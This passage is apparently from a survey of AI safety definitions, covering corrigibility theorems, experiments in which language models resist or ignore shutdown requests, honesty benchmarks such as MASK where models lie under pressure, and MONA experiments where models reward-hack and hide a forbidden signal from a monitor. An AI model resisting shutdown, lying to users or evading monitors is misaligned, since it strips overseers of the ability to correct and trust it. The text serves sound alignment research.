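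Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, returns to the conditions of Soares and colleagues but gives the agent five separate utility terms instead of one combined reward:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for a person's approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, −1 otherwise.
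4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well the agent could achieve various other goals.
5. Usefulness at the task.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these terms, with weights far enough apart that gains on lower-priority terms can't make up for a violation of a higher-priority one. Suppose the weights are 20, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and usefulness ranges from −1 to 1. Acting without approval lowers the deference term by 40. The other four terms can change by at most 7, 12, 5 and 2, or 26 in total, so the agent waits for approval.

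Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, every optimal agent of this kind waits for approval, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth, avoids side effects and only then pursues its task. This holds whatever the agent and the person know, and even if the person makes mistakes. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the designer rewards the agent more for waiting than for anything else. The truthfulness term also allows the agent to mislead people by carefully choosing which true statements to make.

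Nayebi shows that corrigibility doesn't guarantee good outcomes, so proving that the agent benefits people requires further assumptions of caution and vigilance. Nayebi's theorem assumes that the person is vigilant, whereas Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure the person's vigilance.

A further theorem covers many rounds, imperfectly learned terms, and agents that build others with the same five terms. It bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, but its conditions are very restrictive. The discount factor γ means that a reward one round ahead counts γ times as much as a reward now. To prevent future rewards from making a violation today worthwhile, each safety margin has to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is roughly the sum of the weights. The margin for low impact is at most that term's own weight, α₄. Three other weights are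 larger than α₄, so W is more than 4α₄. The condition therefore requires α₄ > 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/9.

The theorem covers only agents that care very little about the future, which fits Thornley's finding that patient agents are harder to keep shutdownable. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the upper bound on the failure probability contains a factor of about 1.1 billion, so the bound is informative only if the learning errors are minuscule. The guarantee that people benefit requires the task to be worth, in every round, at least B, the most that any round can be worth, and even then it allows no error.

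Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one modified by a hacker, will ever violate these conditions, though it is feasible to check for violations within a limited number of steps.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining features of these designs. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of a lower good can outweigh a higher one.

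### Thorstad's restatement

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) states the problem relative to particular circumstances and replaces the shutdown button with a request to shut down, which people can make in any form. It also drops the rule against an agent causing its own shutdown, because an agent that is about to do terrible damage perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) goes further and proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down, so that an agent that escaped human control would turn itself off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the danger of such an agent manipulating people into shutting it down, which Soares and colleagues raised, is not so serious.

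In the version Thorstad cares about most, the circumstances are those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. People often cite theorems like Thornley's in reply to the suggestion that "we could just turn it off", but Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support this reply without further assumptions.

Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request to stop also gives the agent information, since people's alarm is evidence that something bad will happen if it continues. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this idea to give an agent a reason to accept being switched off, because its estimate of what people want may be wrong. Thornley's theorem also assumes that the agent is indifferent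 to whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, but an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent.

Thorstad also criticizes a theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023). The theorem implies that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in some new situations, provided that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. On this assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes might easily steal an albino snake because it had never met one in training, but real systems generalize much better than that.

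Soares and colleagues argue that uncertainty about what people want isn't enough to make an agent let people stop it. An agent built to maximize people's inner satisfaction, for example, might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and study the question carefully, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Carey and Everitt add that an agent uncertain about what people want may ignore instructions if the person giving them isn't very rational or if the agent started with the wrong assumptions. Thornley considered training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but saw no way to be confident that the dislike was strong and general enough. Thorstad replies that people would need this specific dislike only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

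Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent that is certain of its goal, and sees no value in being corrected, has a reason to weaken people's power to override it, even if the goal is human welfare. If 800 people out of 8 billion hold that power and everyone's welfare counts equally, harming all 800 would reduce total welfare by at most one ten-millionth. The argument doesn't apply to agents that are uncertain about their goals. It also assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to Thornley's agents.

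Thorstad also objects that POST sacrifices too much usefulness. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game, or press a button that extends the game and collect 1,000. An ordinary agent always extends the game, while a POST-agent chooses each length about half the time and averages about 500 coins. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness still gives both agents the maximum score, because it compares each agent only with the best result for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss may be smaller in practice, since people can decide how long an agent runs.

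Thorstad seems right that none of these theorems shows that an AI would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. They are more convincing when used as Thornley uses them, to identify which conditions a safe design has to violate. Thorstad's version is harder to test, because nobody can run an experiment in which the agent's actions would really lead to an existential catastrophe.

### What language models do when asked to stop

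In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models mathematics problems and told them partway through that continuing would lead to their shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Instructing the models to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining to three models how to comply eliminated the resistance, which suggests that unclear instructions caused much of it.

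Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) developed a more general test in *ShutdownMod*. They insert a shutdown request into a recording of an AI agent at work and see whether a model stops. The model can check a digital signature to confirm that the request comes from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two software benchmarks and a set of real conversations with developers. Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one benchmark, 3.6 percent on the other, and 1.4 percent on the conversations. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one benchmark, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 percent. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, often to finish the task.

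Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on that benchmark rose to 47.5 percent and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 percent. Biyani and colleagues also hid false requests in files that the models read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 and Grok 4.6 for 15, but Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. So the models that were more suspicious of real requests were generally less likely to stop for false ones.

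These rates measure only the first of Soares and colleagues' five conditions. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown.

### Whether corrigibility is easier to define than alignment

Some parts of corrigibility can clearly be specified without a theory of human values. An evaluator can check records to see whether a model stopped after a signed request, and can test for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) using only trajectory lengths and the agent's choices.

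Shutdown itself is harder to define than it looks. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all its machines at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building safely might require parts of the agent to run for days. Soares and colleagues found no simple rule for such cases. They also didn't know how much effort an agent should spend on staying shutdownable, since one that did so "at all costs" might waste enormous resources checking itself repeatedly.

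Manipulation is harder to define. An agent can avoid shutdown by influencing its user's decision, whether by doing its job well or by using flattery or threats. Thornley notes that only flattery and threats count as resisting shutdown, and that the difference depends on what people prefer. A general definition would have to specify which influences on a person are acceptable, which is also one of the main difficulties with idealized judges.

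It is also unclear whom the agent should obey. A signature can prove who sent a request, but not whether that person has any right to control the system or is asking for something reasonable. Carey and Everitt suggest that control by a democratic process might be better than control by a single user, though they expect inappropriate requests even then.

Corrigibility is therefore easier to define than alignment mainly when the definition leaves these questions out. POST leaves out the most, and partly for that reason it may be the easiest to train. But it covers only shutdown, so an agent that satisfied it perfectly could still deceive the people trying to correct its goals.

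## Truthfulness and myopia as substitutes for alignment

People can correct an AI only if they know what it is doing, and a deceptive system can keep them from finding out. Some researchers therefore aim first for truthfulness. Others aim for *myopia*, which means pursuing only the reward of the current step or episode. A myopic system would have no reason to act for the sake of effects after that point. Both properties are much easier to state than alignment, though neither amounts to it.

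### Saying what is true and saying what one believes

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- A system is *truthful* if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- It is *honest* if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- It is *undeluded* if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful, but a system can be honest or truthful without being both. Suppose a travel assistant has an old timetable and believes a train leaves at 9:00, but it now leaves at 9:30. If the assistant tells a passenger 9:00, it is honest but not truthful. If it says 9:30 because it wants the passenger to miss the train, it is truthful but dishonest. The condition on answers in the ELK problem is a form of honesty, not truthfulness.

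Evans and colleagues nevertheless propose truthfulness as the public standard, because an outsider can check whether a statement is true without first deciding what it means for an AI to believe something. A developer could also evade an honesty test by building a system so hard to interpret that nobody could tell what it believed.

Evans and colleagues also worry that enforcing honesty could backfire. Suppose a sales assistant earns reward for sales and loses reward for saying anything it doesn't believe. It could sell more of a useless cold remedy by saying that the remedy works. Training might stop it from making that claim, but might instead lead it to believe the claim, which would earn more reward. They call this "strategic delusion". The assistant would then be honest but would still mislead its customers.

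No system can avoid every false statement, so their proposed standard is to avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system should have been able to recognize this. The test depends on what information the system had and how well current AI understands the subject, but not on why the system made the statement. The travel assistant breaks the standard if it could have looked up the new timetable, but not if the railway changed the time a minute ago without announcing it.

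The standard permits true statements that mislead, though Evans and colleagues suggest asking a truthful system follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would call its earlier answer misleading. It also permits silence. A system that never says anything is perfectly truthful and honest, so developers also have to aim for usefulness.

Somebody also has to judge what is true. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the judges and use them for censorship or propaganda. The judges may also know less than the AI. In the extreme case, they would be like a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

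### A causal definition of deception

An agent can deceive without saying anything false. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, cover such cases by extending causal diagrams to several agents. On their definition, an agent S deceives another agent T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
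3. S does not believe φ.

One approach defines belief and intention by behaviour, to avoid arguments about whether an AI has a mind. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knows φ is true and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. It intends an effect if that effect was its reason for acting. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) states the condition for intention as a test: if the effect were guaranteed to happen anyway, acting differently would serve the agent at least as well.

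The main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and its opponent sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone.

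In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if it retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending. It would get only 1 by retreating, because the opponent would attack. The weak signaller's bluff meets all three conditions:

- The signaller defends in order to prevent an attack. If the opponent were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat.
- The opponent acts as though the signaller is strong, and would attack if it knew otherwise, so it has a false belief.
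- The signaller doesn't act as though it believes it is strong, since it defends whatever its type.

The definition excludes honest mistakes. A tennis umpire who wrongly believes a ball was in, and says so, gives the player a false belief but doesn't deceive them. A submarine also doesn't deceive another if it sends the correct location of a minefield and noise garbles the message.

If belief is defined by behaviour, an agent can know something without "believing" it. A strong signaller can see that it is strong, but it doesn't count as believing this because it would defend whether or not it was strong. The definition therefore wouldn't capture all of a model's latent knowledge. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

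Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, adapted this work into a looser definition of *strategic deception*: systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome. This definition also covers failed attempts, which suits a safety test because a model that fails to deceive people today may succeed later.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Early benchmarks measured whether answers were correct. TruthfulQA, published by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans in 2022, tests how likely a model is to produce plausible misinformation. Larger models did worse at first because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, but even larger models later did better. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that higher scores on such tests may show only that a model knows more, not that it is more honest.

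MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. It has 1,500 examples, including 500 kept private to detect models trained on the public ones. Each example concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to say something false, perhaps while drafting a press statement.

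The researchers also ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief. Another language model identifies what each response asserts, and a program compares the results. *Honesty* is whether the model's statement under pressure matches its belief, and *accuracy* is whether its belief matches the truth. A model whose recorded belief is that the poverty rate was 4 percent, and which gives that figure in the press statement, is honest but inaccurate.

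Of the 30 models Ren and colleagues tested, Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that accuracy and honesty scores measure different things. The lying rates don't measure how often models lie in ordinary use, because contributors wrote the prompts to make a group of existing models lie.

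Newer models have scored much higher. Scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which is based on the private examples, are the share of examples in which the model didn't lie. The top scores are about 96 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72 percent, or 82 percent when it could reason before answering. Changing a model's internal activity also helps. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that this raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6 to as much as 81.2 percent.

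Progress has not been steady. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 45 percent for Code World Model. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic report from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4 percent. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, says this model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows are false, if it judges them fairly harmless.

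Companies also use MASK to set limits. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) measures deception as the rate at which the model lies on a modified version of MASK. An earlier xAI safety framework set the limit at 50 percent. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that, a week after publishing that framework, the company announced a coding model with a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI argued that this wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The limit was very lenient, but because it was a number, anyone could see that the model had exceeded it.

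### What a high MASK score leaves open

A model can score well by avoiding the question. Scale Labs reports that models gave an evasive response or had no clear belief in 25 to 35 percent of examples, depending on the model, and both outcomes count towards the honesty score. In the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4 percent, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of examples, so more than a third of Claude's score must have come from examples in which it neither lied nor told the truth.

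In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of the benchmark's makers defended this choice by arguing that a model that always evades the question never asserts a falsehood, so its lying rate should be zero. That is reasonable for a measure of lying, but it makes "honesty score" a misleading name.

Lying also requires an intent to mislead. MASK relies on realistic prompts in which a false statement would probably mislead someone, rather than checking for intent in each response. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that this is risky because a change of context can easily change what a language model seems to believe, and because models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. MASK's makers tried to avoid both problems by leaving out obvious fiction and prompts that present new evidence.

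They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether its statements had been true. Its answers agreed with MASK's verdicts 83.6 percent of the time. This supports the claim that the model knew its false statements were false, but it is weaker evidence of intent to deceive, because the follow-up is much like asking the neutral question again.

Some cases are unclear even to a careful judge. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests an automated detector, includes an example in which the model continues a user's draft that says George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter. The detector counted continuing the draft as asserting the claim, but the benchmark's judge did not. Such cases accounted for 11 of the detector's 13 false alarms in that category.

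A high score may also be a poor guide to behavior in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a game of social deception. It found no statistically significant relationship, though 12 models are too few to rule one out. GPT-5 had a high honesty score and won about as often as the average model. These results are compatible because MASK measures whether a model tends to lie under pressure, while winning the game depends on how well it can lie.

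The deluded sales assistant would also get full marks for honesty on MASK, because it sincerely recommends the useless remedy whether or not anyone pressures it. Only MASK's accuracy score would reveal the problem, and only because somebody else knows that the remedy is useless. Consistent answers can show that a model has a stable belief, but not that the belief is true. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to be dishonest, to test lie detectors on cases where they know whether the model is lying.

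### Why UK AISI starts with honesty

UK AISI chose honesty as the first target of its alignment research. It thinks honesty, at least on some subjects, is probably necessary for superintelligent systems to be safe, because a deceptive system could hide information that people need to keep it under control. It also expects many routes from a misaligned system to large-scale harm to involve deception. An honest system would also help with further research, since people could ask it whether a plan might cause harm and wouldn't have to worry that it was sabotaging their work.

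Another reason is practical, as UK AISI considers honesty relatively easy to be precise about and sometimes possible to verify. In the debate safety case, for example, the aim is to train a system to be honest while tolerating some errors.

But UK AISI also lists "develop formalisations of 'honesty'" among its open problems. It says debate currently targets correctness, a stricter requirement than honesty. A system that gives a wrong answer in good faith is honest, but debate training would still penalize it. UK AISI hopes that a formal definition of honesty would let debate work with less computation and less stable arguments. This seems plausible, because a protocol that only had to prevent deliberate errors might tolerate accidental ones. So honesty is easier to define than alignment, but nobody has yet defined it well enough for use in debate.

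Even perfect honesty wouldn't make a system safe. An AI that runs a company's servers could answer every question truthfully and still copy itself to outside computers, and people might not find out unless somebody asked. Conversely, a useful system can be dishonest. A bank might run a decoy chatbot that pretends to be a confused customer to waste fraudsters' time. The chatbot says false things on purpose and meets Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, but it does more good than harm.

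Honesty is valuable when people know what to ask and can act on the answer. If an auditor asked the server AI every day whether it had copied itself, an honest "yes" might come in time for people to stop it. UK AISI says that honesty isn't enough for people to rely on AI systems for alignment research, since an honest researcher can be wrong.

### Which plans myopia rules out

In reinforcement learning, an *episode* is one attempt at a task, and it consists of steps at which the system acts and may receive a reward. Ordinary training favours actions that lead to high rewards later in the episode as well as now. At step i, the best action is the one that maximizes the expected value of

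r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + …,

where r_i is the reward at step i and γ is the discount factor. Myopic training sets γ to 0, so only r_i counts. In a weaker form of myopia, every reward in the episode counts but nothing after it does.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the stricter form of myopia to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*. In this kind of hacking, an agent follows an undesired plan that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough on its own.

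In one of their test environments, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The designers want the agent to push in one block and stop, but the agent can use one block to obstruct the camera and then push both into the hole. If the intended plan takes 10 steps and the hack takes 30, the intended plan earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the hack earns 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. Ordinary training therefore favours the hack, but myopic training does not, because obstructing the camera earns no immediate reward.

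But walking towards a block also earns no immediate reward, so a purely myopic agent wouldn't learn the intended plan either. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") addresses this by having an overseer estimate, at each step, how much the action improves the agent's prospects, and adding that estimate to the reward. The agent can then learn long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer in advance. As with Christiano's approval-directed agents, the foresight comes from the overseer's judgement.

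In a causal influence diagram, this removes every path that runs from the agent's present action through later states or rewards to its utility. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by misleading the overseer about what the action will do.

### The MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in the camera environment and in two tasks for a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, but ordinary reinforcement learning also gave earlier steps credit for later rewards.

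In the first language task, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as a set in which every answer was the same. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

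In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. In the researchers' synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but was more doubtful about an English applicant with identical finances. The monitor detected almost nothing, but changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced the model's performance. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its performance.

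In the camera environment, agents that optimized over more steps were more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon long enough for good performance but too short for the agent to block the camera.

The source of the approval also mattered. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the result as the approval. The hidden signals came back because the copy responded to the summary's tone, so the signals earned approval. The overseer therefore has to judge a step by whether it looks sensible rather than by its outcome.

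This is convincing evidence that myopic training can prevent hacks that the overseer can't detect, because the monitor in the loan task didn't detect them under ordinary training. But the environments were simple and designed to make such hacks possible. The language tasks had only two steps each, and in the programming task, the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

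### Longer aims from short-sighted training

Setting γ to 0 makes the training objective myopic, which anyone can check by reading the code, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained system is myopic. Language models learn by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create. If developers gave a model a lasting character in some other way, it may pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged. They cite Richard Ngo, who argued against myopic training in 2020.

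For example, suppose one model's only goal is to get approval for its present step, and another's is to gain influence after its release. The second model behaves well in training because engineers won't release it otherwise. Both always choose the step with the highest approval, so they earn the same reward, and training does not favor the first. This is an inner alignment problem. Engineers could test for myopia by offering a model one point now or ten points later, but a model hiding its long-term aims would take the one point.

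A truly myopic system can also be dangerous if a single step can do enough harm. A trading program that optimizes only its next order could place one large enough to crash the market. In the programming task, the model can also cheat in one step by writing code that recognizes the expected tests and returns stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making steps small enough to evaluate, but they expect this to become a strong constraint for very capable systems, whose individual actions could have large effects.

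Some useful systems depend on looking ahead. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move in their second game that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who didn't understand the move wouldn't have approved it, so MONA would probably not have found it. Missing the move would have brought no safety benefit, because the rules of Go define winning exactly and leave no faulty reward to exploit. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate, and didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

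Where it works, myopic training makes oversight easier, because overseers can judge one step at a time instead of looking for hidden connections between many steps. But it doesn't make the system honest about each step. A system can earn immediate approval by telling users what they want to hear, and MONA can't prevent that. Farquhar and colleagues suggest combining MONA with methods that help people judge individual answers, such as debate.

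## When the formal target is met and the safety property still fails

The flattery that MONA can't prevent is one example of a gap between a formal target and the intended property. Such gaps can open in at least three ways:

- *Underdetermination*: many different things satisfy the definition, and most of them are not what people wanted.
- *A missing channel*: the definition restricts some of the ways a system can affect the world and overlooks another.
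- *Optimization of a proxy*: the definition usually agrees with the intended property, but a system can score higher on one by doing worse on the other.

### Underdetermination: the search for a model's beliefs

The ELK problem is hard partly because people can't label the questions that matter most. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method meant to work without labels. CCS searches inside a language model for something that behaves like a belief. If a model represents whether statements are true, a statement and its negation should get probabilities that add up to one. Burns and colleagues thought few other features of a model were likely to have this structure.

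The method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model reads both, and researchers record its activations, the numbers inside the network at that point. They subtract the average for all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements, to remove the effect of the final word. A probe then converts the activations into a probability that each statement is true. If these probabilities are p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", training minimizes the average over all questions of

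(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalizes uncertainty, since otherwise a probe could get a perfect score by always answering 0.5. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. Answering 0.5 to both gives a loss of 0.25. The loss is zero only if one statement gets 1 and the other gets 0.

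Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe trained without correct labels was 71.2 percent accurate, against 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's stayed above 80. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop. This weakens the evidence that the probe had found what the model internally represented as true rather than what it would output.

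A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss has no special connection to knowledge. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is 0. For example, h could be 1 (yes) if the question has an even number of letters and 0 (no) otherwise. "Are cats mammals" has 14 letters, so h = 1, and "Are dogs reptiles" has 15, so h = 0. Both answers happen to be right, but the loss would be zero even if every answer were wrong.

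A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. To reverse the answer about cats, we replace 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8. The original loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02, but only because its second term shrinks when a probability is near 0 and not when one is near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by replacing that term with min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which gives both versions a loss of 0.02. We can reverse any set of answers this way, so for any probe and any possible pattern of answers, some probe gives that pattern with the same loss.

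The theorems prove that these probes exist, but they don't prove that training will find them or that a simple probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with planted distractors. They asked the language model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others. The unsupervised methods fell to chance at judging the reviews, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

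A model trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before it had a clear effect. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end.

The consistency requirement seems to have contributed little. Principal component analysis, which ignores consistency and looks for the direction in which activations vary most, made similar predictions. Requiring consistency with more laws of logic might not help much either, because language models can simulate other people's beliefs, and those beliefs may be perfectly consistent. The human simulator in the ELK problem, for instance, would pass any such test if the human were consistent enough.

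### Attempts to repair the search

One repair is to remove the distractions first. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) average the activations for the two statements in each pair, which should cancel out whatever differs between true and false. They then group pairs with similar averages and normalize each group separately. On film reviews with random words added, the method raised the accuracy of CCS from 53 to 77 percent. They also found that distractions generally had weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. But they acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

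Schouten and Bloem's *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) helps explain why CCS often worked. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 100 to 66 percent when they trained probes on the consistency term alone, but stayed at 100 percent with only the confidence term. The confidence term favours directions along which activations vary a lot, and in a well-made set of opposites, truth is often one of these directions. They replace the loss with a calculation that has an exact solution and indicates whether a dataset isolates a single contrast. This makes the method more reliable, but someone still has to build a dataset in which that contrast is between true and false.

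*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious repair, which adds the requirement that labels be *mutually predictable*, meaning that the model can infer each label from all the others. The method searches for a set of labels that fits this requirement and penalizes contradictions. For example, if honesty is labeled more harmless than lying, a model that understands harmlessness will expect writing correct code to be labeled more harmless than cheating on the tests. On TruthfulQA, the method reached 90.9 percent accuracy, compared with 63.0 percent for CCS. On checking solutions to mathematics problems, it reached 77.0 percent, compared with 67.0 percent for CCS.

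This is a substantial improvement and suggests a reply to the theorem. Many sets of labels may be consistent, but a model trained on a huge amount of human writing won't assign them all the same probability. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops this idea mathematically, treating the trained model as a prior that favours some patterns of behaviour over others. The reply works when the true labels are the most probable ones under the model. Wen and colleagues also tested a case where the intended labels weren't the most probable. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and their method did no better than guessing.

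Methods meant to elicit the truth can track another feature instead. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods, including CCS and a method related to Wen and colleagues' that takes less compute, and found none of them reliable. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. On the question of whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

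Another option is to return to labels. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled examples of misbehaviour to train a second "honest persona" that reviews a model's answers. This avoids underdetermination to the extent that the labels are right and the persona stays honest on new kinds of question, but ELK was meant for cases where nobody can be sure of either.

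### A missing channel: acting through a second agent

An agent might break something because nobody thought to tell it not to. *Impact measures* are meant to prevent this by penalizing an agent for changing too much, so that designers don't have to list everything people value. One of the best known is *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Alex Turner and colleagues proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). AUP penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve various other goals.

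Let R(s, a) be the agent's ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and let a₀ be a baseline action, usually doing nothing. Designers also choose some auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on the i-th of these if it took action a now and then pursued only that reward. A common version of the penalized reward is

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀),

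where both sums run over the auxiliary rewards and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer achieve goals that require the vase. An agent that takes over a power station can achieve many goals better than before, and it pays for that too, because the formula counts changes in both directions.

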